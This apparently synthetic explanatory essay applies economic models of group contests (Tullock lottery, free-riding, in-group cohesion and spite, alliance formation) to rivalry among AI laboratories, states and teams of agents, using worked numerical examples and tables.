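# Competing coalitions of AI developers, states and agent teams as intergroup contests

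## What is a group contest, and why describe AI rivalry as one?

In a group contest, members of rival groups each spend resources to raise their own group's chance of winning a prize. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015), a review of laboratory experiments, lists warfare between countries, competition between political parties, team sports and team incentives inside firms as examples. In all of these, the losers cannot recover what they spent, whereas losing bidders in an ordinary auction keep their money.

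The usual model goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 mathematical treatment of rent-seeking, which means spending money to obtain a privilege such as a monopoly or a tariff. Tullock pictured it as a lottery in which each player buys tickets, one ticket wins, and the organiser keeps the ticket money. Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990), in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*, replaced the single players with groups of different sizes.

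Take two groups, A and B. Write X_A for everything that A's members spend between them, and X_B for everything that B's members spend. Group A's chance of winning is its share of the total:

p_A = X_A / (X_A + X_B)

If group A's members spend 30 and group B's spend 20, A wins with a probability of 60 per cent. If A then doubles its spending to 60 and B still spends 20, A's chance rises only to 75 per cent, because each further unit adds less than the one before. If both groups double their original spending, A's chance stays at 60 per cent. Economists call any rule that turns each side's spending into its chance of winning a contest success function. The rule used here, in which a group's chance equals its share of total spending, is called the Tullock lottery form.

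Other rules make small leads count for more, for example by raising both totals to some power before taking the share. As that power grows, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the side with the larger total is certain to win. Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, point out that p_A can also stand for the share of the prize that group A receives, instead of its chance of winning the whole prize. The two readings are equivalent for contestants who care only about averages, so the formula can describe companies splitting a market as well as a race with one winner.

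### Free-riding, and what kind of prize it is

A group contest differs from a contest between individuals because the members of each group decide separately. In Konrad and Morath's version, each group has n members, and each member chooses how much effort to make. If the group wins, every member receives an amount Q, including those who made no effort. A member's expected payoff is the group's chance of winning times Q, minus that member's own effort, and does not include the teammates' payoffs.

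Suppose two groups of five, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100 to each member of the winning side, and each group has spent 25 so far. If one member of A spent one more unit, A's chance of winning would rise from 50 per cent to 26/51, or about 51 per cent. That gain is worth 0.98 to her and the unit costs her 1, so she doesn't spend it. But the gain would also be worth 0.98 to each of her four teammates, making it worth 4.9 to the group as a whole. Economists call this free-riding: leaving the effort to other members while sharing in the win. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025) treats it as one of the key differences between contests among groups and contests among individuals.

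*Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik and Lee, 2025) models groups whose members value the prize differently but have the same cost per unit of effort. When no member sabotages their own group, the one who values the prize most contributes all the effort and the rest free-ride completely. In experiments, by contrast, Sheremeta's review finds that there is usually very little free-riding, and that people spend well above what the theory predicts for selfish players.

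How much a member has at stake depends on whether the group must divide what it wins. Most real prizes have both a public and a private component, which Esteban and Ray (2001) separate in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*. Every member enjoys the public component in full, however many members there are. Examples are a shorter working day and a 10 per cent tariff that protects each domestic producer equally. Members must divide the private component, such as an extra billion dollars for Medicare or an allocation of water rights. The public component is public only within the group, and outsiders may get nothing from it or even suffer from it.

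In the example above, the winners shared the prize without dividing it. If the five winners instead had to split a single prize of 100, each would gain 20. An extra unit of spending would then be worth about 0.2 to the member who paid for it, and the members of A would want to cut their spending well below 25.

Larger groups can win more often than smaller ones, even when their members have to divide the whole prize. Esteban and Ray show that this happens when the burden of effort on each member rises at least as fast as the square of the effort. Small contributions are then easy to make, and many of them together outweigh a few large, difficult ones. The economist Mancur Olson had argued in 1965 that large groups are weak because each member's contribution matters less and each share of a divided prize is smaller, but Esteban and Ray show that his argument holds only under narrow assumptions.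 Every laboratory experiment on group size that Sheremeta reviewed found that larger groups were more likely to win.

A victory can also hurt some of the winners. In Baik and Lee's example, regions compete to host a new airport, which would bring jobs to some residents and noise to others. Under some conditions, the only person in each region who spends anything on the contest is the one the airport would harm most, and that person spends it to make the region lose. Winning an AI race could also hurt some people in the winning country, such as workers whose jobs the winning systems take over.

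### Three rivalries in AI

Economists have already modeled AI developers as contestants. In the main example of *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms earn shares of a prize according to a Tullock-type function, and a footnote adds that the players could be nation states such as the United States and China. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), three laboratories choose how much computing power to put into research, while a contest over who arrives first allocates a commercial prize. But each contestant in these papers is a single decision-maker, so the models cannot represent free-riding or disunity within a contestant. Studying coalitions requires a group contest model, in which each contestant has members who make their own choices.

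The first AI case is one or more laboratories allied with a government. A bloc here means a set of laboratories, suppliers and government bodies that act together against another such set. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the Trump administration. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary and several signatories sell competing models, so the signatures alone do not make them a bloc. Some evidence suggests that people expect such blocs to form. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which teams acted as governments and technology companies. In the game, American companies typically sided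 with the American government and Chinese companies with the Chinese government. The findings rest on three facilitators' memories of role-play, and a real company must also consider its shareholders and foreign customers.

When national AI programmes compete, each state is a contestant, and its members are the ministries, public laboratories, armed forces and taxpayers who contribute. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work) or to pause. Each state's chance of winning depends on the gap between them in factors such as computing power, research progress and GDP. The prize is geopolitical supremacy, and the winner's share of it is a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the winner takes everything; below 1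 the loser still gets something, such as spill-over benefits from the other side's technology. Security from a foreign rival would be a prize shared by all citizens of the winning state, while profits and contracts would be divided among them.

Contests between teams of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own, are much smaller and more clearly defined. In team-versus-team training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and teams of agents improve by playing against other teams in games such as capture the flag. Developers can also set teams of ready-made language-model agents against one another without further training. If every agent on the winning side receives the full reward, the prize is shared by design. These payoffs are known because a developer wrote them down, whereas a ministry's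 payoffs have to be guessed.

### Five conditions

The contest formula gives a number for any two rivals, but its predictions are useful only if five conditions hold at least roughly.

- Groups have clear membership. Everyone who spends belongs to A or to B. An investor with stakes in two rival laboratories gains something whichever of them wins, and so does a chip maker that sells to both, which leaves them less reason to pay for either victory.
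- The prize does not depend on spending. Armies that fight over an oilfield do not add oil to it. AI research may well add to what there is to win, and it may also destroy it: Gan and Fudenberg and Koh both include a risk of catastrophe that rises as the technology advances and ends the payoffs of every contender.
- Members bear their own costs and can free-ride. A laboratory whose government pays for its data centres does not face the trade-off in the example above. Nor does an AI agent, unless its reward goes down when it uses more energy or computing time.
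- Relative spending decides who wins. Theft weakens this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the stealing of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of algorithmic secrets among the most common events in their games, and where stealing is easy, one side's research budget also strengthens the other.
- The spending is lost whoever wins. Money that went into lobbying is gone. A laboratory that comes second in a race still owns its chips and can rent them out.

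When one of the model's conditions fails, its predictions are wrong in a predictable direction. If research enlarges the prize, some of the spending that looks like waste is investment, so the model overstates the loss. If contestants can recover part of what they spend, each unit costs them less than the model assumes, so they will spend more than it predicts. If someone else is paying, free-riding no longer holds spending down. Overlapping membership should make a rivalry milder than the model predicts, provided that the people who belong to both groups have a say in what the groups do.

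### What unity costs

The question matters because politicians and companies cite their rivals to argue for effort on their own side. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which said of a proposal to halt work on superintelligence that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite Xi summit progress* (2026) covered that refusal and the accord with the six American companies in one story. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such appeals may work. Konrad and Morath cite social psychology research going back to the 1960s for the view that conflict with an outside group is likely to strengthen favouritism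 towards one's own.

The contest model can represent cohesion as the weight *a* that members give to their teammates' payoffs when they choose their own effort, from 0 (none) to 1 (the same as their own). At *a* = 0, the member in the example counts only her own gain of 0.98 from contributing her unit, so she keeps it. At *a* = 1, she also counts her teammates' gains, which brings the total to 4.9, so she contributes it. Her group now free-rides less and, if the other group does not respond, wins more often, which looks like an improvement to its members.

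If the other side hears the same kind of speech about her side, its members also become more cohesive and spend more, and the odds return to even. Both groups have then spent more without improving their chances of winning. Economists use "conflict spending" for the resources that contestants use up to win a larger share of the prize, and "dissipation" for the part of the prize's value that this spending consumes. In the model, free-riding holds back each group but saves the two groups money overall, so an appeal that ends it on both sides makes both poorer.

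Adding the two sides together like this treats either side's victory as equally good. Someone who believes the world would be much worse off if the other side won can fairly object, and for many people in the AI debate this is the main concern. But the objection is about how much a better chance of winning is worth, and neither side's chance improves when the rival matches every increase. A defender of rallying one's own side therefore needs a reason to think that the rival will not, or cannot, rally to the same degree.

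## How much do rival groups spend, and what does cohesion add?

In the earlier example, each group of five spent 25. This is the model's equilibrium, where no member can gain by changing only her own spending. The derivation works for any two groups of n members each, provided that every member of the winning group gains v and each unit of effort lowers the payoff of the member who makes it by one unit.

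If a member of group A spends slightly more, A's chance of winning rises, per extra unit, by

X_B / (X_A + X_B)²

which is the slope of the contest formula. When both groups have spent 25, this comes to 0.01, or one percentage point per unit. The member gains v times this amount and pays 1. She therefore keeps spending until the two are equal:

v · X_B / (X_A + X_B)² = 1

Members of B face the same condition with A and B exchanged, and both conditions can hold only if the groups spend the same amount, X. The left-hand side then becomes v/(4X), so X = v/4. With v = 100, each group spends 25, for a total of 50.

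Group size does not affect the answer, because the condition concerns only the group's total spending. Five members might spend 5 each, or one might spend 25 and the others nothing. Sheremeta notes that all but one of a group's members could free-ride in equilibrium. Katz and colleagues were the first to show that size makes no difference to a group's chances when every member of the winning group enjoys the whole prize. Cheikbossian and Fayat (2018) explain in *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts* that each member of the larger group contributes less, and the larger number of contributors exactly offsets this. Their example is a green lobby and a producers' lobby fighting over an environmental regulation.

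The prize is worth 500 in total, since five winners each gain 100. Selfish groups of five spend 50 between them, a tenth of the prize. Selfish groups of fifty would still spend 50 between them, but their prize would be worth 5,000, so they would use up only one per cent of it. Larger groups use up a smaller share of the prize because each member can leave the work to more people.

### Adding cohesion and spite

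Suppose now that members have some cohesion *a*. Some members may also want the rivals to do badly, which Konrad and Morath represent by subtracting each rival's payoff, weighted by *s*.

When a member of A spends another unit, her group's chance of winning goes up and the other group's goes down by the same amount. She counts her own gain in full, the gains of her n − 1 teammates at the weight *a*, and the losses of the n rivals at the weight *s*. Her cost is still 1, since nobody else pays for her unit. So the only change to the calculation is that a larger stake, V, replaces v:

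V = [1 + a(n − 1) + sn] v

Each group then spends V/4. For n = 5 and v = 100:

| Cohesion *a* | Spite *s* | Stake V | Each group spends | Both spend | Share of the prize used up | Each member's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 10% | 45 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 200 | 50 | 100 | 20% | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 125 | 250 | 50% | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 250 | 500 | 100% | 0 |

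A fairly mild concern for teammates is enough to double spending. At full cohesion, each group behaves like a single player competing for a prize of 500, and the groups together spend half the prize, whatever their size. If members are also fully spiteful, willing to give up a unit of their own to take a unit from a rival, the groups together spend the whole prize. Each group's chance of winning is 50 per cent in every row.

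Konrad and Morath consider only spite of zero or more, but the formula also works with a negative *s*, which means that members wish the rival well. With *a* = 1 and *s* = −0.8, the two terms cancel, so the stake falls back to 100 and each group spends 25 again. In this model, devotion to one's own group raises spending only when regard for the rival is too weak to offset it.

Under the Tullock lottery form, the odds of winning also respond fairly weakly to differences in spending. Sheremeta's general model raises both groups' totals to a power r, and equilibrium spending in the even contest grows in proportion to r. If r is 2, two fully cohesive groups spend the entire 500 even without spite.

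### Cohesion as a prisoner's dilemma

So far both groups have had the same stake. If the stakes differ, A's members stop spending when V_A · X_B equals the square of total spending, and B's members stop when V_B · X_A does. The groups must therefore spend in proportion to their stakes. Two results follow:

A's chance of winning = V_A / (V_A + V_B)

Total spending = V_A · V_B / (V_A + V_B)

Hu and Treich (2018), in *Intergroup conflict with intragroup altruism*, solve this version of the game. They take each group's altruism towards its own members as given and ask what happens when one group has more of it.

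Let A be fully cohesive and B selfish. The stakes are 500 and 100, so A wins with a probability of five in six. A spends 69 and B only 14. A's members together can expect 417 from the prize, which leaves them 347 after costs. B's members are left with 69. The expected net payoffs for the whole group, with A's first in each pair, are:

| | B selfish | B fully cohesive |
|---|---|---|
| A selfish | 225, 225 | 69, 347 |
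| A fully cohesive | 347, 69 | 125, 125 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by being cohesive whether B is cohesive (125 against 69) or not (347 against 225), and the same is true for B. Yet each gets only 125 if both are cohesive, compared with 225 if neither is. The pattern holds for equal groups of two or more members. The share of net payoff lost when both become cohesive grows with group size; it is 44 per cent for groups of five and approaches half for very large groups.

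A group does not choose its cohesion as a single player chooses a move, so the dilemma applies only where someone, such as a party leadership or an officer corps, can raise or lower it. Hu and Treich observe that military discourse repeatedly appeals to group loyalty. Opposing leaders who make such appeals may each be giving their own side sound advice.

Part of the gain from one-sided cohesion comes from discouraging the rival. If B's members did not notice the change in A and went on spending 25, A's best total would be 87 and its members could expect 301 between them. The remaining 46 of the gain comes from B cutting its spending once it knows about the change. Hu and Treich find that a group with the smaller stake spends less when its opponent spends more, while a group with the larger stake spends more. If B is already cohesive and A becomes cohesive too, B raises its spending from 69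 to 125.

In either case, total spending rises. Hu and Treich point out that this is not obvious, because uneven contests are usually less intense than even ones, and greater cohesion on one side can make a contest uneven. Stakes of 500 and 100 produce total spending of 83, compared with 150 for two stakes of 300. But 83 is still well above the 50 that two selfish groups spend, so the unevenness offsets some of the increase but never all of it.

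Spite follows a different pattern. If two fully cohesive groups face each other and one also becomes fully spiteful, its own net payoff falls from 125 to 111 and its rival's falls from 125 to 56, so a leader who cared only about her own group's payoff would not want it to be spiteful. She might want spite against a selfish rival, because it would raise her group's payoff from 347 to 372 by scaring the rival into spending almost nothing.

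### How much cohesion would evolution supply?

Even if cohesive groups do better, natural selection need not have made people very cohesive, because a gain for the group is not the same as a gain for the member.

When one fully cohesive person and four selfish teammates compete against five selfish rivals, she spends 69 and her teammates spend nothing, because at that level none of them gains by adding more. Her group wins five times in six, and its members' expected payoffs total 347. Each teammate expects 83, but she expects only 14, the same as each rival and less than the 45 she would expect if she were selfish too.

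Konrad and Morath ask what level of effort would survive in these conditions, using Mark Schaffer's 1988 definition of evolutionary stability for small populations. A behavior is stable if a single individual who departs from it, a mutant, does no better than the average of everyone else. Relative success matters in a small population because an individual can get ahead of the average either by gaining or by making others lose.

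In this model, the two groups make up the whole population. Suppose all ten contestants spend the same amount, and then one member of A spends one more unit, which raises A's chance of winning by one percentage point. She and her four teammates each gain 1, and the five rivals each lose 1. The other nine contestants together lose 1, or 1/9 on average, so relative to that average she gains 1 + 1/9 before her costs. Selection therefore favours spending as if her stake were 111 instead of 100.

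In general the stake is multiplied by 2n/(2n − 1), and each group's spending becomes

X = Qn / (2(2n − 1))

where Q is Konrad and Morath's symbol for the value v that each winner gains. For groups of five that is 27.8, about 11 per cent more than the 25 that selfish members spend. The effect is small because it depends on how far the rivals whom a member harms outnumber the teammates whom she helps, and they outnumber them by exactly one. For pairs the increase is 33 per cent, and for groups of fifty it is one per cent. For two single players, who have no teammates to help, spending doubles and uses up the whole prize.

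Konrad and Morath then let selection act on preferences instead of on effort directly. Each person has some *a* and some *s*, and chooses effort accordingly. Their second theorem states that the stable combinations are those with *a* and *s* of at least zero that satisfy

a = 1 / ((2n − 1)(n − 1)) − (n / (n − 1)) s

Multiplying both sides by n − 1 and moving the spite term across gives

a(n − 1) + sn = 1 / (2n − 1)

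The left-hand side is the sum in the stake V. Setting it equal to 1/(2n − 1) gives V = 2nv/(2n − 1), which agrees with the result for effort.

For groups of five, the condition is 4a + 5s = 1/9. Without spite, *a* is 1/36, or about 0.03. Without cohesion, *s* is 1/45, or about 0.02. Any combination between these two that satisfies the condition is equally stable. Altruism and spite are substitutes because a member chooses only how much to spend, and spending both helps teammates and harms rivals. Someone who spends 5.6 out of affection has the same payoff as someone who spends 5.6 out of malice, so selection determines only the weighted sum of the two motives. A member with slightly more of one motive must have slightly less of the other, or they will spend too much and end up with a below-average payoff.

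This result applies to a fixed amount of fighting, and it does not imply that hostile people are less loyal or that rivalry leaves loyalty unchanged. Konrad and Morath derive from it the testable prediction that both motives should be weaker in larger groups, and note that both vanish as groups become very large.

Konrad and Morath's argument relies on people being unable to see each other's motives. They assume that each person believes everyone else shares her preferences, so no one puts in less effort because she knows a teammate is generous. The argument does not rely on kinship or on cohesive groups outlasting others, and the result holds even if the population is reshuffled into new groups after every contest.

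Cheikbossian (2021), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group altruism in intergroup conflict over (local) public goods*, instead assumes a very large population whose members compete in teams of two and can see how much everyone cares about their partner. In a large population, players gain no advantage by lowering the average payoff, but a player's known character still affects how others behave, and this can work against altruism. If partners' efforts add up, a partner who sees that you care will leave more of the work to you. Selection then favours people who care less about their partner than average, and with two teams it keeps doing so without reaching a stable level.

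Altruism can survive in that model if each partner's effort makes the other's more useful, as when two people carry a heavy table, or if many teams compete. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one person's effort can replace another's. With two teams, Cheikbossian's formula gives a stable weight of −1/3 when the elasticity is 2, meaning that partners are mildly spiteful towards each other, and +1/3 when it is one-half. With ten teams and an elasticity of 2, the weight is about 0.76.

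Whether evolution would produce altruism or spite within a group therefore depends on details that vary from one contest to another. *The evolutionary stability of in-group altruism in productive and destructive group contests* also finds that stable altruism is always stronger where effort destroys the prize than where effort enlarges it. Cheikbossian's teams gain nothing collectively from becoming more altruistic. Two teams with an altruism weight of +1/3 each spend a third more than selfish teams, still win half the time, and have a net payoff 11 per cent lower.

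### Cohesion built by other means

Selection gives Konrad and Morath's groups of five a cohesion of about 0.03, far short of the 0.25 that doubles spending, let alone 1. Strong cohesion therefore has to come from somewhere else. According to Sheremeta's review, punishment of free-riders, communication within the group and leadership are among the mechanisms that raise cooperation, and more cooperation within competing groups automatically means more competition between them.

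Some of these mechanisms do not depend on affection. When the same groups compete repeatedly, members can threaten to stop contributing as soon as one of them shirks. Cheikbossian reports an earlier study of his own in which such threats sustained full cooperation within groups, under as wide a range of conditions in the larger group as in the smaller one. Members who cooperate out of fear of the consequences spend as much as members who cooperate because *a* is 1, so the motive affects neither the rival nor total spending.

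A group can also change how it divides its winnings. Suppose the prize is 500 in money. An equal split gives each of five winners 100 and leaves the earlier figures unchanged. If the winners instead divide the money in proportion to their contributions, a member who contributes nothing gets nothing. Cheikbossian notes that this eliminates free-riding and turns the group contest into one between individuals. Each of the ten contestants then spends 45, for a total of 450. The scheme would look successful to someone who measured only effort, even though it uses up most of the prize. The total is far more than two fully cohesive groups would spend, because members also compete with their own teammates for a larger share.

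### What makes the effect smaller

All the figures above assume that each unit of effort costs the same. Esteban and Ray argue that this is often wrong. People who contribute time have less of it left after each hour, so the next hour is harder to give up. People who contribute money and cannot borrow freely must divert it from increasingly important uses. Esteban and Ray expect this to affect poorer groups most, since they have worse access to credit and tend to contribute time. By the same reasoning, a coalition of rich companies comes closer to the constant-cost case than a volunteer movement does.

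Cheikbossian and Fayat work out the equilibrium for costs of this kind. If a member's effort of x costs her x²/2, a selfish group of five bears a total cost of 12.5 and a fully cohesive one 62.5, half the figures under constant costs. Cohesion still multiplies costs by five, although it raises effort only by a factor of about 2.2. The dilemma survives in a milder form. Each group gets 238 if neither is cohesive and 188 if both are, while a single cohesive group gets 292 and its rival 144. When both groups become cohesive, each loses 50, compared with 100 under constant costs.

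Caps on spending can do more. If no member can spend more than 10, a group of five cannot spend more than 50, however devoted its members are. Two cohesive groups would then spend a total of 100 instead of 250, and making them spiteful would not raise that. With a limit of 5 per member, cohesion would not change spending, because two selfish groups that share the cost equally are already at the limit. A cap works only while it holds, and cohesive members have a strong reason to get it raised. A parliament that votes a fixed research budget is under pressure to vote a larger one the next year if its members believe the country's security depends on winning.

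Inequality between the groups limits how much they spend. According to the formula for total spending, the two groups together always spend less than the smaller of the two stakes, so very high spending requires strong feeling on both sides. If B is selfish and its members stand to gain 100 each, the total stays below 100 however fervent A becomes, because a side that is almost sure to win has little reason to spend more.

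A badly outmatched group may not want to be cohesive. Suppose A has five members and B has two, and each member still has 100 at stake. When both groups are selfish, size makes no difference and each wins half the time. Once A is fully cohesive, B's two members can expect 19 between them if they remain selfish but only 16 if they become fully cohesive, because their extra effort leads A to spend more and they are still likely to lose. The dilemma disappears because A gains from cohesion whatever B does, and B then does better to stay selfish. Total spending is therefore 83, compared with 143 if both groups were cohesive.

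In the same example, group size makes no difference when selfish groups compete for a fully shared prize. Cohesion gives the larger group an advantage, because each member counts the gains of more people. When the winners must divide the prize, large selfish groups are at a disadvantage, and Hu and Treich calculate how much altruism it takes to reverse this, which depends on how much of the prize is shared. If half of its value is shared by the whole group and half must be divided, a group of ten is more likely to win than a group of five once both have an *a* above 0.02. If all of it must be divided, the larger group wins only one time in three when both groups are selfish, and full cohesion in both raises its chance only to one half.

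Once members care even slightly about their teammates, and part of the prize is shared, recruiting allies improves a group's odds and strengthens its existing members' resolve. It also raises total spending. In the contest between fully cohesive groups of five and two, total spending would rise from 143 to 250 if the smaller group recruited three equally devoted members.

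## Can forming blocs reduce total spending?

The groups in the examples so far existed from the start, and making them more cohesive raised total spending. But contenders who form a bloc may have been fighting each other beforehand, and a bloc that ends their fight saves what they were spending on it. Whether forming a bloc raises or lowers total spending therefore depends on the contest it replaces.

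### Four contenders for one prize

Suppose four contenders want a prize worth 100 that the winners must divide, such as the profits from a market. The Tullock lottery form still decides who wins. They could compete in four ways.

When all four contenders fight each other, an extra unit of spending raises a contender's chance of winning by the amount the other three spend, divided by the square of total spending. If everyone spends x, this is 3x/(4x)², or 3/(16x). Multiplying by the prize of 100 and setting the result equal to the unit's cost of 1 gives x = 18.75, so the four spend 75 in total.

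**Two pairs fight, and then the members of the winning pair fight each other for the prize of 100.** In the second fight, each member spends a quarter of the prize, 25, as before. She has an even chance of winning, so she expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25. Winning the first fight is therefore worth only 25 to each member, and each pair spends a quarter of that, 6.25. Total spending is 12.5 in the first fight and 50 in the second, or 62.5.

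Suppose two cohesive pairs compete for a prize of 100, and the winning pair splits it peacefully in half. Each member counts her partner's half as well as her own, so the stake is the full 100. Each pair spends 25, for a total of 50.

Suppose two loose pairs compete and the winning pair shares the prize peacefully. Each member counts only her own half, so the stake is 50. Each pair spends 12.5, for a total of 25.

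| Arrangement | Total spending | Each contender's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| All fight all | 75 | 6.25 |
| Two pairs, then the winners fight | 62.5 | 9.4 |
| Two cohesive pairs that share | 50 | 12.5 |
| Two loose pairs that share | 25 | 18.75 |

This is the best theoretical case for blocs. Even fully cohesive pairs waste less than four separate contenders, provided that they share what they win and feel no spite. With spite, the cohesion formula gives total spending of 25(1 + *a* + 2*s*). With full cohesion (*a* = 1), an *s* of 0.5 brings the total back to 75, the same as for four separate contenders.

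If all four contestants agreed to share the prize, they would spend nothing. In *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, a survey of formal models, Bloch (2010) reports that in theory everyone often joins a single alliance for this reason, so economists have to explain why universal peace does not always prevail.

### The order of the fights

The figure of 62.5 comes from a two-stage contest, in which groups compete first and the members of the winning group then compete with each other. Wärneryd used such a model in *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization* to argue that a federal system wastes less on distributional conflict than a single central government. If regions first lobby against each other, and the towns in the winning region then compete for the money, the towns spend less in total than if they had all lobbied the central government at once.

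Katz and Tokatlidu (1996), in *Group competition for rents*, found that groups of unequal size waste less than equal ones. If three of the four contenders ally against the fourth, and would have to fight each other after winning, each has so little to gain from victory that the alliance wins only one time in ten. Total spending falls to about 17, but most of the benefit goes to the fourth contender, who expects a net gain of 81.

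The saving disappears if the fights happen in a different order. In *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests*, Dasgupta and Gupta (2024) compare the possible sequences for two equal pairs. If each pair first fights internally to choose a champion, as parties do in primary elections, the contenders spend 25 in those fights and the champions then spend 50 against each other. If the internal and external fights take place at once, the contenders spend 50 within the pairs and 25 between them. Either way, the total is 75, the same as when all four contenders fight one another.

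Postponing the internal fight until after the contest between groups reduces total spending because members know that winning will lead to another fight that requires more spending, so they spend less on winning. Münster (2004), in *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, identifies this as the main source of Wärneryd's result. When the two fights are simultaneous, members have already committed their internal spending by the time their group wins, so winning leads to no further spending.

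Groups do not get this saving if they choose the order of their fights themselves. In Dasgupta and Gupta's model, if one pair postpones its internal fight and the other fights on both fronts, the pair fighting on both fronts wins two times in three. Its members expect 11.1 each, compared with 9.4 if both pairs postpone. Members of the pair that postponed expect 5.6 each. Both pairs therefore fight on both fronts, and everyone expects 6.25.

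### How an outside fight reduces infighting

Münster also explains why infighting often subsides when an outside conflict intensifies. In his model, each player divides one unit of time between productive work, the fight inside the group and the fight between groups. More work makes the prize larger.

In Münster's formulas, if four players form two pairs and the fights within and between pairs are equally decisive, players devote half their time to infighting, a quarter to the outside fight and a quarter to work. If the outside fight becomes more decisive, so that each pair's total effort in it is raised to the power 2 instead of 1, infighting falls to 40 per cent, the outside fight rises to 40 per cent and work falls to 20 per cent.

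Münster calls this the "group cohesion effect", but his players care only about themselves, so their cohesion *a* is 0 throughout. They fight each other less because their time now earns more elsewhere. The total time they spend fighting, inside and outside the group, also rises from 75 to 80 per cent. Conversely, when the internal fight becomes less decisive, players put more time into the outside one.

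Both effects depend on limited resources. When Münster's model has a prize of fixed size and no limit on spending, what the players spend on one fight does not affect what they spend on the other. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips is closer to the case with limited resources, while one that can raise money for any promising project is closer to the case without a spending limit.

### The alliance puzzle

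With four contenders, everyone gains if both pairs form. With three, two contenders have less incentive to ally against the third. Suppose the prize is 450. If all three fight separately, each spends 100 and expects a net gain of 50. If two ally and agree to split the prize equally, each has a stake of 225, while their rival's is 450. The allies spend 50 between them, the rival spends 100, and the alliance wins one time in three. Each ally still expects a net gain of 50, while the rival now expects 200.

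If the allies would have to fight over the prize after winning, each ally's stake falls to 112.5. Together they spend 18 against the rival's 72, win one time in five and expect 13.5 each. The alliance halves total spending in the first case and cuts it slightly further in the second, but only the player outside it benefits.

Economists call this the alliance puzzle, or the paradox of alliance formation, because real alliances are common. In a survey, Bloch concludes that two players in a three-player model have no reason to ally unless their efforts are more effective combined than separate. Konrad's *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances* surveys several features that the basic model leaves out, including efforts that reinforce each other, limited budgets, information exchange and favouritism within the group.

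Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, tested the theory with an alliance of two players against one. Allies who expected to fight over the winnings put less into the joint effort than allies who would share them. After winning, former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), a Max Planck Society press release about the study, reports that even allies who would share the prize peacefully together spent half as much as their opponent, the ratio the theory predicts.

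A 2010 working-paper version by Ke and colleagues gave different results. In it, 240 students in Munich played 12 rounds each, mostly for a prize of 450. The two allies together spent about a third of the prize, roughly as much as their opponent and about three times the predicted amount. They did not spend significantly less when they expected an internal fight, and they fought each other about as hard as strangers did. The evidence on how allies behave before victory is therefore mixed, but having fought side by side did not make them spend less against each other in either version.

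In these experiments, the rules determined whether the winners fought. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, a study of 282 students, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) instead let the winning allies choose between splitting the prize equally and fighting over it. An equal split paid each ally 225, and a fight had an expected value of only 112.5, so players who cared only about money should never have fought. Many did, and they spent 165 each on average, which reduces the expected value of fighting to 60.

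Fights were more likely when a peaceful split gave one ally 70 per cent and the other 30 per cent, although even the smaller share, 135, was worth more than a fight. They were also more likely when one ally had contributed much more than the other to the joint victory. In one version of the game, the allies declared publicly beforehand whether they intended to share peacefully. Most said they did, but these non-binding declarations did not make fights less likely.

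### Commercial rivals inside a national bloc

Suppose the four contenders are AI laboratories, two American and two Chinese, competing for a world market worth 100. If each competes against the other three, they spend 75 in total. If each country's laboratories form a bloc and share what they win, the total falls to 50 when the blocs are cohesive and 25 when they are loose. With five laboratories on each side, the total would fall from 90 to 50 with cohesive blocs and 10 with loose ones.

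A bloc reduces total spending only if it settles the rivalry between its own members. The signatories of the September 2026 accord are not known to have agreed to divide their markets. Those that compete with one another and with Chinese laboratories at the same time are in the simultaneous case, with spending of 75. A government would not reduce total spending either if it held a domestic competition to choose a national champion and then had the winner compete against the foreign champion.

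In a press release, the Max Planck Society advises allies to agree on how to divide the winnings before the conflict starts. Bloch calls an equal split a soft rule and a split in proportion to effort, as in the earlier example, a hard rule. Two equal groups do better if both choose the soft rule, but each has an incentive to choose the hard one.

With two pairs of laboratories, if both pairs use the soft rule, each laboratory expects 18.75. If the American pair switches to the hard rule, its members compete so intensely for their shares that the Chinese pair gives up. Each American laboratory then expects 25, and each Chinese laboratory expects nothing. If the Chinese pair also switches, each of the four expects 6.25 and total spending returns to 75. A government that awarded contracts to its laboratories in proportion to their research spending would be using the hard rule.

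The same policy can therefore lower spending in one country and raise it in another. Turning commercial rivals into a cohesive bloc on each side cuts spending from 75 to 50. If the laboratories already share winnings through fixed contract shares or pooled patents, making them more cohesive raises spending from 25 to 50. These figures exclude customers' losses from the end of domestic competition, which may exceed the companies' savings.

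### When every member enjoys the whole prize

These savings depend on the prize being divisible. When members are selfish, each group spends a quarter of what one member gains from victory. With a prize of 100 and groups of two, each group spends 6.25 if the winners will fight over the prize, 12.5 if they will share it equally, and 25 if each winner can enjoy all of it.

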